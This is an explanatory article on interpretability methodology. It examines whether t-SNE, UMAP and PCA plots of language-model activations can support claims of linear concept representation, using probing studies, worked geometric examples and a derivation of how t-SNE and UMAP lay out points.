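# Judging claims of linear concept structure from t-SNE and UMAP plots of neural networks

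## What a claim of linear concept structure says, and the plots offered for it

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns them into lists of numbers, and passes those lists through a stack of layers. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each activation vector has 4,096 entries, and researchers treat it as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers study how such networks work inside, and much of their work is about how these points relate to concepts that people recognise, such as sentiment, truthfulness or the language of a text. A popular answer is that each concept has its own direction in the space.

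Nobody can see 4,096 dimensions, so papers that give this answer often include an embedding plot, a two-dimensional picture of the points. These plots are usually made with t-SNE or UMAP, which are both nonlinear methods. Two clouds of different colours serve as evidence that the network represents the concept linearly, and one mixed cloud as evidence that it does not. The strength of this evidence depends on what "linearly" means, and researchers use the word for at least four different things.

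### A direction for sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, used film-review prompts built from one template. Each prompt begins "I thought this movie was" and continues with an adjective and a verb that are either both positive ("incredible", "enjoyed") or both negative ("horrible", "hated"). The researchers ran the prompts through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and recorded the activation vector at the adjective, which gives one point per prompt at each layer. They also gave each point a concept label, positive or negative, which the network never receives.

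The simplest way to get a direction from these points is the difference in means. Let μ₁ be the average of the positive points and μ₀ the average of the negative ones. The vector Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀ points from the negative average to the positive one. It is a candidate for the concept direction, a vector along which activations shift when the concept is present or increases. Scaling Δμ to length one gives w. The sentiment score of any activation h is the dot product w·h, which measures how far h lies along w.

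Tigges and colleagues derived directions in four other ways, including from the weights of a linear classifier and from the axis along which the points vary most. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference in means had a similarity of 0.99 with the classifier's direction and 0.95 with the axis of greatest variance, compared with 0.005 for a random direction. The agreement is close, but little besides sentiment varied in the prompts, so the methods had few other differences to pick up.

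### The linear representation hypothesis

The general idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They take over a distinction between a strong form, on which all the features that a network uses are linear directions, and a weak form, on which some are. (A feature, in their usage, is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure in a network or to change there.)

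The strong form is false as stated. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. No single counterexample can refute the weak form, because it covers only "some" features and a defender can always reply that the counterexample isn't one of them.

They propose claiming linear representation for one case at a time, and argue that such a claim is well defined only once it specifies a model, a location in that model, a feature and a dataset. Given those four, the feature counts as linear if some matrix W and offset b exist such that Wh + b predicts the label with an average error of at most ε. The person making the claim also has to state this tolerance.

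The standard way to look for such a W and b is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression that predicts a concept from activation vectors. Researchers usually score the probe by its held-out accuracy, the accuracy on examples not used to train it.

The four conditions make a large practical difference. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the moves of Othello games. Linear probes on its activations distinguished white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. Changing only the definition of the feature, to "my stone" against "your stone", raised the accuracy to 99%. The dataset can matter as much. Vector arithmetic on GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, solved 75% of the word analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one.

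The survey also distinguishes between forming a representation and using it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but no probe score can show whether later layers use that information to produce the output.

### Four claims under one word

In papers on language models, "sentiment is linear" can mean any of the following.

| Claim | What it requires of the points | For sentiment at one layer |
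|---|---|---|
| Separability | One flat boundary (a hyperplane) puts each labelled group on its own side. Distances and the shapes of clusters do not matter. | Some w and b give w·h + b > 0 for positive texts and ≤ 0 for negative ones. |
| Shared direction | The shift from "without the concept" to "with it" points the same way in every context. | The arrow from negative to positive is the same for formal and casual texts. |
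| Graded line | Points lie farther along one direction as a quantity grows. On the strict reading, equal steps in the quantity give equal steps along a straight line. | Lukewarm praise lies between neutral and enthusiastic text. |
| Use | Nothing about where the points happen to lie. When someone moves a point along the direction, the model's output changes as predicted. | A push toward "positive" makes the model's next words more favourable. |

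A concept can be separable without having a direction shared across contexts, and vice versa. Suppose that all negative texts sit at the origin of a plane, positive formal texts at (1, 0) and positive casual texts at (0, 1). The line x + y = ½ separates positive from negative, but the shift from negative to positive for formal texts is at a right angle to the shift for casual ones. Now suppose that all texts lie on a line, with negative and positive formal texts at 0 and 1, and negative and positive casual texts at 10 and 11. The shift is the same in both contexts, but no single boundary separates positive from negative.

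Real models fall in between. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,536 short texts built from 221 events. Each event appears in a positive and a negative version, in four tones and for four kinds of audience. The study took one activation vector per text and subtracted the negative vector from the positive one in each matched pair. The average difference for held-out events pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from the training events, with a median cosine of 0.953–0.975 across three models.

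For a single pair of texts, however, the shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of the difference, and part of the remainder varied systematically with tone and audience. Some of that remainder is surely wording rather than sentiment, since the two texts use different words. Still, the shared direction describes an average, and saying that sentiment "is" this direction leaves out most of what changes between a positive text and its negative counterpart.

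A graded claim covers the middle of a scale as well as its ends. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, derived a vector for each of 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They varied one number in an otherwise nearly constant prompt, such as the dose of Tylenol a user reports having taken, and activation along the emotion vectors varied with it. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the derivation on Google's Gemma 2 27B and found that the axis of greatest variance among the vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is).

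A correlation of 0.72 shows a clear trend, but it accounts for only about half of the variance in the ratings and does not distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. Choi and Weber (2026) looked for a curve in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. In Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, they found the emotions in a V shape with neutral near the vertex, but the bend was modest and a linear approximation still worked well.

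*Negative Before Positive* (2026) offers a different kind of graded evidence, from an intervention, which means changing an activation on purpose to see whether the output changes as predicted. The study added multiples of a difference-in-means vector to the activations of 50 neutral prompts in three small models, and the measured valence rose steadily with the multiple (rank correlation above 0.89). This result bears on whether the models use the vector, but leaves open whether the activations of ordinary texts of increasing warmth line up along it.

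Evidence that a model uses a direction also depends on the dataset. In another model, Pythia-1.4b, Tigges and colleagues swapped only the component of the activations along the sentiment direction between matched positive and negative texts. When the direction was the difference in means, the swap reversed the model's preference in 82% of the template prompts but in only 17% of phrases from real film reviews. With a direction optimised for the swap, the rates were 100% and 54%. These figures come from the best layer for each method.

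Detecting a concept and changing it can also call for different directions. A good probe avoids directions in which each class spreads widely, so it tilts away from the difference in means, Δμ. Under simple assumptions, the best separating direction is Σ⁻¹Δμ, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between Δμ and Σ⁻¹Δμ in three models, with side effects on unrelated text held equal. For both sentiment and truthfulness, the best direction for steering (adding the direction to the activations) was closer to Δμ than the best direction for probing was. This difference appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So even when sentiment is linearly separable and the model uses it, "the sentiment direction" can refer to two different vectors.

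*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) studied the activations that OLMo-2 models form at the end of an instruction. A linear probe identified the task from these activations with over 98% accuracy. But copying the activations from two layers at once into a run without the instruction had a larger effect than the two separate effects combined, so information that a linear probe can read can still affect the output nonlinearly.

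### The plots, and how papers use them

Most of the plots use one of three methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most and plots each point by its coordinates on the top two or three. Because PCA is a linear projection, its axes are directions in activation space, but they may be unrelated to the concept because PCA ignores the labels.

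t-SNE is a nonlinear method that places points in a plane so that near neighbours in the data stay near neighbours. Its axes correspond to no direction in activation space.

UMAP has a similar aim and lays out a weighted graph of nearest neighbours. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) preferred it to t-SNE for plotting GPT-2 and LLaMA activations because they considered it better at maintaining global relationships.

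Some papers use PCA, t-SNE and UMAP together. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) gave two models the same reasoning problems in several languages and plotted the activations at every layer with all three methods. In the layers near the input and output, the points cluster by language. In the middle layers the languages mix, and the researchers infer that these layers encode more universal meanings.

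They also measure similarity in the full space. For English and Chinese versions of the same problem in Llama-3-8B, average cosine similarity rises from 0.58 at the first layer to 0.85 in the middle and falls to 0.36 at the last. The rise supports the view that the versions come closer together, but it does not show that the middle layers have lost the distinction between languages. A small, consistent offset between English and Chinese would be compatible with a cosine of 0.85 and still let a hyperplane separate them.

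More often the plot accompanies a probe. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) trained linear probes to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.914 on the TruthfulQA benchmark. AUROC is the chance that a random true answer scores above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing. The paper also includes a t-SNE plot of the layer-14 activations, with a caption that describes distinct clusters "consistent with 0.914 AUROC". The evidence for separability comes from the probe, so the claim would be equally well supported without the plot.

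*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses a three-dimensional PCA plot. The study injected each of 100 concepts at each of ten positions in a prompt and plotted the resulting activations at the prompt's last token. In each of the three models, ten separate clusters, one for each position, appear at a certain layer. By the last layer, the clusters partly mix again in LLaMA-3.1-8B but stay separate in the other two models. But each point is an average over 30 repetitions, which removes much of the spread that single activations would show.

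Bigoulaeva and colleagues plotted their instruction vectors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a linear projection that uses the labels to spread the classes apart. In two dimensions, the tasks formed clusters that no straight line could separate, whereas an earlier paper's t-SNE plot had shown separate task clusters. The probe's accuracy of over 98% showed that the tasks were nonetheless separable. The researchers suggest that the separation lies in dimensions their projection did not capture.

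Of the four claims, an embedding plot cannot support the one about use, because it shows only recorded activations, not what the model would do if someone changed them. The other three concern which side of a hyperplane a point lies on, the angle between two shifts, and the order and spacing of points along a line. A plot can be evidence for one of these only to the extent that the reduction from thousands of dimensions to two preserves the relevant geometry.

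## Why visible clusters and a linear concept are different things

Even an error-free embedding plot, in which points are close together exactly when they are close in activation space, would be weak evidence about linear structure. Clusters depend on the distances between points, but linear separability does not. The two calculations below show how large the mismatch between clusters and separability can be. Both use idealised models rather than points produced by a network.

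### Clusters without a line

For example, four tight clusters of equal size could lie in a plane, centred on (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Suppose a concept is present when the two coordinates have the same sign, so that it is present in the clusters at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent from the other two. Swapping the labels "present" and "absent" gives the pattern called "exclusive or", or XOR.

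Neighbouring centres are 2 apart. If the clusters are much narrower than that and contain enough points, each point's near neighbours all share its label, so a plot that preserves neighbours shows four separate groups, each a single colour.

No straight line separates the two colours. A linear rule predicts "present" when w₁x + w₂y + b > 0. It classifies both "present" centres correctly only if w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, which together imply b > 0. It classifies both "absent" centres correctly only if w₁ − w₂ + b ≤ 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which together imply b ≤ 0. These conflict, so every line gets at least one centre wrong.

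No line can correctly classify all four points in a set with one point from each cluster, because the segment joining the two "present" points crosses the segment joining the two "absent" ones. If the whole dataset is divided into such sets, any line misclassifies at least one point in each, so no line classifies more than 75% of the points correctly. The line x + y = 1, which separates the cluster at (1, 1) from the other three, achieves 75%.

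Even 75% overstates how much linear information there is. Both classes have their mean at the origin, so the difference in means is zero. If the clusters are symmetric, each class is also symmetric about the origin, so scores along any direction have an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing.

The 75% limit is a useful baseline for real probes. In the online discussion *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, one commenter reported preliminary results from probes for two features, whether a text began with the name "Alice" and whether a product review was positive. The probes exceeded 90% accuracy on each feature but reached at most 75% on their XOR. Another commenter pointed out that a probe gets about 75% on an XOR just by computing "or".

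### A line without clusters

Now suppose there are two classes of points in 4,096 dimensions, the hidden size of Llama-3.1-8B. Each point is its class's mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 in every coordinate, and the two means are 4 apart.

The best linear rule projects each point onto the line through the two class means and separates the classes at the midpoint. Along that line, each class is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred 2 units from the midpoint. The rule misclassifies a point only when noise moves it more than 2 standard deviations towards the other class, so it is right 97.7% of the time.

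A researcher doesn't know the means and has to estimate them, but 1,000 labelled points from each class are enough to find the direction with the simplest available method, the difference in sample means. Each coordinate of the estimate has sampling noise with variance 1/1,000 + 1/1,000 = 0.002, so over 4,096 coordinates the squared length of the noise is about 8.2. The true difference has a squared length of 16, so the estimate has a squared length of about 24.2, and its cosine with the true direction is 4/√24.2 ≈ 0.81. Along the estimated direction, the class centres lie about 0.81 × 2 ≈ 1.63 standard deviations from the cut, which gives about 95% accuracy on new points.

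The distances between points show almost none of this. If a fixed point's noise in some coordinate is ε, that coordinate adds an amount with mean 1 + ε² and variance 2 + 4ε² to the point's squared distance to other points of its own class. Since ε² averages 1, the squared distance over all d coordinates has a mean of about 2d = 8,192 and a variance of about 6d = 24,576, or a standard deviation of about 157. For points of the other class, the gap between the means adds 4² = 16 on average, only a tenth of a standard deviation.

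The 30 nearest neighbours are the closest 1.5% of the 2,000 points. The cutoff that admits them lies about 2.12 standard deviations below the average squared distance for the point's own class, and about 2.22 below the average for the other class. A normal curve has 1.7% of its area below the first value and 1.3% below the second. So about 17 of the 30 neighbours share the point's class, or 56%, where chance would give 50%. A plot faithful to these neighbourhoods would show one mixed cloud. (PCA would do better here, since the gap between the means makes the concept direction the one with the greatest variance.)

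As the means move apart, neighbouring points come to share a class, but this takes a much larger gap than the linear rule needs. *A Sampling-Based Domain Generalization Study with Diffusion Generative Models* (2023) gives a standard argument that comparing distances separates two such classes only when the gap exceeds the order of the fourth root of d, which is 8 here. The table compares three gaps with the four-cluster example. It also gives the silhouette score, with the two concept labels taken as the clusters. This score ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

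| Idealised case | Best linear accuracy | Same-class share of 30 nearest neighbours | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clusters in a plane | 75% | 100% | 0.29 |
| 4,096 dimensions, means 4 apart | 97.7% | 56% | 0.001 |
| 4,096 dimensions, means 8 apart | 99.997% | 74% | 0.004 |
| 4,096 dimensions, means 16 apart | over 99.999% | 99% | 0.015 |

For the four clusters, a point's average distance is √2 to its own class (half of which is 2√2 away) and 2 to the other class, so the silhouette score is (2 − √2)/2 ≈ 0.29. With means 4 apart in 4,096 dimensions, the typical distances are √8,192 ≈ 90.51 and √8,208 ≈ 90.60, which differ by about 0.1%. In the last row, a neighbour plot would show two clearly separate clusters while the silhouette score stayed close to zero, so the score is a poor predictor even of how the plot will look.

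Work on clustering has long distinguished the two kinds of separation. Dasgupta (2013), in *Experiments with Random Projection*, measures the gap between two Gaussian clusters in units of their radius, which is about √d because nearly all the points lie in a thin shell at that distance from the centre. The radius here is 64, so means 4 apart are 0.06 radii apart, compared with 0.63 for a set of handwritten digits that Dasgupta measured. By this standard, two Gaussians that differ in only one coordinate are poorly separated, though it may be possible in principle to tell them apart.

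Brubaker and Vempala (2008), in *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering*, distinguish "hyperplane separability" from separability by distance. Adding noise coordinates leaves a separating hyperplane intact, but with enough of them, methods that compare distances fail. For example, two unit Gaussians with means 4 apart form two visible clouds in a plane, but in 4,096 dimensions, where the other 4,094 coordinates are noise, distances between points no longer reveal the two groups.

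Real activations don't have equal, independent noise in every coordinate. According to *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier* (2024), whether distances bunch together depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data (roughly, how many independent ways the points vary) rather than on the length of the vectors. If the noise filled only 100 dimensions, the standard deviation of the squared distances would fall from 157 to about 24, and by a similar calculation roughly 80% of a point's neighbours would share its class. *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data* (2009) shows that neighbour methods also work well in high dimensions when the class means differ enough in enough coordinates. A mixed plot can therefore hide an almost perfectly linear concept, but the example can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

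### Low separation scores for hate speech

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured how far apart pairs of concepts are in the activations of two language models, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and the older, much smaller BERT-large. They averaged the final-layer activations over each of 100 sentences per class, then divided the average distance between classes by the average distance within them. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

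With cosine distance, the ratio for computer science against Shakespeare was 1.41 in one model and 1.49 in the other. For information security against the theory of computation, it was 1.36 and 1.51. For hateful against non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election, it was 1.012 in both models. Three-dimensional PCA plots showed two clusters for each academic pair and a single mixed cloud for the tweets. The researchers concluded that for hate speech the separation between class averages "collapses entirely".

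A cosine ratio of 1.012 is compatible with anything from no linear signal to a nearly perfect one. In the hidden-direction example, with means 4 apart on either side of the origin, the ratio is about 1.002, yet a linear rule is still right 97.7% of the time.

Ponde and colleagues also modelled each class as a Gaussian in the top 50 principal components. Differences between the class means contributed only 6–7% of the estimated divergence between hateful and non-hateful tweets, and differences in covariance contributed the rest. This is better evidence for a weak signal than the ratio. However, estimating a 50-dimensional covariance from 100 sentences adds a lot of noise to the covariance share, and the analysis leaves out every direction beyond the top 50. They ran no classifier on these activations and looked only at the final layer, and they warn that a lack of separation "does not imply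 that classification is impossible".

In a related task, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*) recorded activations from two Qwen models on 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic. The silhouette scores were only 0.245 and 0.198, but logistic regression, a linear classifier, reached an AUROC of 0.85–0.90 on held-out comments. The four-cluster example has a higher silhouette score, 0.29, but an AUROC of 0.5, so ranking the two cases by silhouette score would put the one with no linear signal first.

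Clusters can also follow a variable other than the concept being studied. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a dataset with six class labels whose points seemed to form about three clusters. In *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability* (2026), t-SNE plots of hate-speech data showed clusters that followed the group a text was about, and for one training method, hateful and non-hateful texts were mixed within the clusters. A hate direction could still exist in that case. If hateful texts were shifted the same way inside every cluster, and the clusters differed only in directions perpendicular to that shift, one hyperplane could separate hateful from non-hateful texts in all of them.

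### Separable clusters without a shared direction

In many dimensions, a hyperplane can separate a few tight clusters under almost any labelling. A plot with tight, single-colour clusters and a successful linear probe are therefore weaker evidence for a concept direction than they seem, even together.

Suppose k clusters in d-dimensional space have affinely independent centres c₁, …, cₖ, meaning that no centre lies in the flat space through the others (no three are on one line, no four are in one plane, and so on). Each cluster has a label yᵢ, either +1 or −1. A hyperplane separates the +1 centres from the −1 centres if some w and b satisfy w·cᵢ + b = yᵢ for every cluster. These are k linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, and they are solvable for every choice of labels exactly when the centres are affinely independent.

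The clusters also need to be tight. Moving a distance r from a centre changes the left-hand side by at most ‖w‖r, so every point stays on the correct side if the clusters' radius is less than 1/‖w‖. *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017) covers the limiting case in which the radius shrinks to zero and separating the clusters becomes the same problem as separating their centres.

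In 4,096 dimensions, up to 4,097 centres can be affinely independent, and randomly placed centres almost certainly are. Ten clusters fall into two groups in 511 ways, and a hyperplane exists for each of them. The margins needn't be small either. If all ten centres are 10 units from one another, the best hyperplane for any five-against-five grouping passes about 2.2 units from every centre. (The same algebra applies to individual points when there are fewer points than dimensions, which is one reason why probes need controls.)

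This argument does not apply to the four clusters in the plane because four points in a plane are never affinely independent. Adding a third coordinate equal to t times the product of the first two moves the "present" clusters to height t and the "absent" ones to −t. The plane at height zero then separates them perfectly, provided the clusters are narrow compared with t.

When t is small, a probe needs large weights to read the XOR. *Compressed Computation* (2025) found something similar in a small artificial network, where both a basic feature and its XOR with another feature were linearly readable, but the weights for the XOR were about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so it tends to favour the basic feature.

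The third coordinate that makes the XOR readable also makes the shifts for the other concepts less parallel. If the first coordinate represents sentiment and the second represents tone (formal or casual), the shift from negative to positive is (2, 0, 2t) for formal texts and (2, 0, −2t) for casual ones, so the cosine between the two shifts is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²). At t = 0 the shifts are parallel. At t = 1 the four centres form a regular tetrahedron and every grouping is separable with a wide margin, but the two sentiment shifts are perpendicular, so there is no shared sentiment direction.

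Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an equivalent formula for networks that learn two binary concepts, and call the XOR component "noise" because it makes the shifts less parallel. They also derive its effect on a probe trained in one context and tested in another. For a difference-in-means probe trained on formal texts, the error on casual texts is approximately Φ(−mα), where α is the cosine between the two shifts, m is half the distance between the casual class averages divided by the standard deviation along the probe, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. With m = 3, the error is 0.1% when α = 1, 7% when α = 0.5 and 50% when α = 0. The formula assumes that the probe's boundary has been moved to the midpoint of the casual texts. Without that adjustment, the error can be larger.

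Neuroscientists use this kind of transfer to test for a shared direction, and call it cross-condition generalisation. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings of neurons in two monkeys that performed the same task equally well. The task had eight conditions, which can be grouped into two equal halves in 35 ways. In the first monkey, a linear decoder could read almost all of these groupings while the cue was on the screen, including the one that corresponded to the rule to follow. But a decoder trained to read the rule in some conditions performed at chance in the others. In the second monkey, the rule carried over across conditions better than any other grouping.

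Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, ran the same kind of test on Llama and Qwen models. The models played a text game in which they answered "left" or "right" to made-up words, and a hidden context sometimes reversed all the correct answers. A linear decoder read the context from the activations with an accuracy of 0.750, but only 0.591 when tested on held-out conditions, where guessing gives 0.5. After the models were trained on the game, these accuracies rose to 0.869 and 0.666. By contrast, in a separate analysis, both accuracies for word identity were about 0.99 and the shifts between words had an average cosine of at least 0.95 across contexts, as expected for a shared direction.

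A probe that is perfectly accurate on held-out examples can still fail on a new kind of input, even when its training data were varied. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2025) trained a linear classifier to tell ordinary text from arithmetic, using texts in five languages and equations written both in symbols and in words. In Gemma-2-9b, the classifier was 100% accurate on held-out examples at every layer after the embedding layer. But it classified maths word problems, which require arithmetic, as language at every layer.

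The word problems formed a cluster separate from both training groups. Kisako and colleagues infer that the model has separate regions for arithmetic in different task formats. Alternatively, the classifier may have learned to recognise short equations rather than arithmetic. Its perfect accuracy on the original clusters is consistent with either explanation.

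## How t-SNE and UMAP place the points

The calculations so far assumed a plot that reproduces every neighbourhood without error. Real plots contain errors because a plane generally cannot preserve all the distances among points in thousands of dimensions. t-SNE and UMAP both convert the distances between activation vectors into a table of neighbour weights, then move points around a plane until the distances there produce a similar table. The loss that each method minimises depends on the vectors only through this table. In normal use, neither method uses the concept labels, which only colour the finished plot.

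### Neighbour probabilities in t-SNE

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. As van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, describe it, the method starts by centring a Gaussian, or bell curve, on each point. For n points x₁, …, xₙ, the Gaussian at xᵢ gives every other point xⱼ the probability

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

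where k runs over all points except i, and σᵢ is the width of the curve. Suppose that there are only two other points, at squared distances 1 and 3 from xᵢ, and that 2σᵢ² = 1. Their weights are e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.050. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

The user controls the widths through a single number, the perplexity. The perplexity of point i is 2 to the power H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of its neighbour probabilities in bits. If 30 points had equal probability and the rest had none, the perplexity would be 30, so it works as a smooth count of neighbours. In the two-neighbour example it is 1.44, because most of the probability falls on one point. For each point, a binary search finds the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity. The widths are small in dense regions and large in sparse ones, and every point has about the same effective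 number of neighbours, however far away they are.

The two directions of a pair usually disagree. An isolated point may have its nearest neighbour at the edge of a dense cluster, and that neighbour has many closer points of its own. t-SNE averages the two directions and divides by n:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

These numbers sum to 1 over all ordered pairs, and each point's share of that total is at least 1/(2n). Van der Maaten and Hinton wanted this minimum because, without it, an outlier's position in the plot would hardly affect the loss.

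### From probabilities to a layout

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the positions in the plane. t-SNE computes a similarity for each pair there too, but with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹.

This curve, a Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom, gives t-SNE its "t". t-SNE uses it to reduce crowding. In ten dimensions, 11 points can all be equally far apart, but in a plane only three can. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by only 4. A plane that shows small distances correctly therefore has no room for all the points at moderate distances. The earlier method SNE used a Gaussian in the plane as well as in the original space, and its points bunched up in the middle.

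The t-distribution has a much heavier tail than a Gaussian. The Gaussian similarity exp(−d²) falls to 1% of its maximum at a distance of about 2.1, while (1 + d²)⁻¹ falls to 1% only at about 9.9. A moderately dissimilar pair can therefore sit almost five times as far apart in the plot, which opens gaps between clusters. These gaps partly reflect the choice of curve, so their width does not measure anything in the data.

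The cost of a layout is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the q's match the p's:

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

t-SNE's cost function penalizes separating close neighbours much more than putting distant points close together. If a pair of close neighbours has p = 0.01 and the layout gives it q = 0.0001, the pair adds 0.01 × ln 100 ≈ 0.046 to the cost. If the values are swapped, so that the layout puts two distant points close together, the pair's own term is about −0.0005. The only penalty is indirect, because all the q's sum to 1 and a large q for this pair leaves less for true neighbours. The cost function therefore constrains long distances only loosely.

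No formula gives the best layout, so the software starts from some layout and improves it step by step. The slope of the cost with respect to one point's position is

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

and gradient descent moves each point a small step in the opposite direction. Two points move together if p exceeds q and apart if q exceeds p. Haridas and Murray (2026), in *On the Abundance of Critical Points of the t-SNE Energy*, write the same cost as a sum of attraction and repulsion. Apart from a constant, it equals

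Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ ln(1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) + ln Σᵢ≠ⱼ (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹.

The attraction on the left acts almost entirely between neighbours, because pᵢⱼ is close to zero for all other pairs. The repulsion on the right acts between all pairs and uses no information about the data. Two clusters with no neighbours in common push each other away until the remaining forces balance.

In the first part of a run, t-SNE multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, a step called early exaggeration. This pulls neighbours into tight clumps that can still move around one another before the layout settles. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) reports that the original t-SNE paper used a factor of 4 for 50 steps, and that van der Maaten's faster 2014 version used 12 for 250 steps.

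t-SNE traditionally starts from a tiny random cloud of points, though many current packages start from the top two principal components. The starting layout matters because the function t-SNE minimises has many critical points, which are layouts where the slope is zero and descent stops. Haridas and Murray study an idealised version of t-SNE with a continuous density in place of separate points. Assuming two conjectures, they construct infinitely many critical points for data spread symmetrically around a centre. These layouts differ by more than a rotation or reflection, and some contain clusters that the data lack.

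### Adding a constant to every squared distance

The neighbour probabilities have a property that matters a great deal for anyone who reads a plot geometrically. Add the same constant c to every squared distance between different points. Each exponential in the formula for p(j|i) becomes

exp(−(‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + c) / 2σᵢ²) = exp(−c / 2σᵢ²) × exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²).

The factor exp(−c / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels at any width σᵢ. The entropy at each width is therefore unchanged, and the perplexity search returns the same σᵢ. All the pᵢⱼ stay the same, and so does the loss for every layout.

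In the two-neighbour example, adding 100 to the squared distances 1 and 3 gives 101 and 103. With 2σᵢ² = 1, the probabilities are still 0.88 and 0.12, but the farther neighbour is now √(103/101) ≈ 1.01 times as far away as the nearer one, down from √3 ≈ 1.73 times.

Multiplying all distances by a constant also changes nothing, because the search multiplies each σᵢ by the same constant. In the lecture *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)*, Verma combines the two operations on three points with pairwise values 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each value and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. If these values are squared distances, a triangle with clearly unequal sides and a nearly equilateral one lead to the same plot.

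An easy way to construct such a dataset is to give every point its own extra coordinate, equal to √(c/2) for that point and zero for all the others. Any two points then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds c/2 + c/2 = c to their squared distance. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that n − 1 dimensions always suffice, and bases its theorems about exaggerated clusters on this invariance.

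This invariance can also help, because noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. Bergam and colleagues plotted samples from two Gaussians in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the dimension rose, the points became almost equidistant, yet the t-SNE plots hardly changed. But only the constant part of the noise cancels. In the earlier example of two classes with means 4 apart, t-SNE removes the 8,192 that noise adds to the average squared distance but keeps the fluctuations of about 157, which are much larger than the 16 that the concept adds.

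The common practice of running PCA before t-SNE breaks the exact invariance. In experiments with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with similar plots but very different separation between clusters.

### UMAP's graph and its layout

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, motivate their method with topology, but the computation amounts to building a weighted graph and drawing it. For each point xᵢ, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours and the distance ρᵢ to the closest of them. It then gives each of the k neighbours the weight

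w(i→j) = exp(−max(0, d(xᵢ, xⱼ) − ρᵢ) / σᵢ).

Here d is the ordinary distance, not its square. Because of the subtraction, the closest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, even if it is far away, so no point can end up isolated in the graph.

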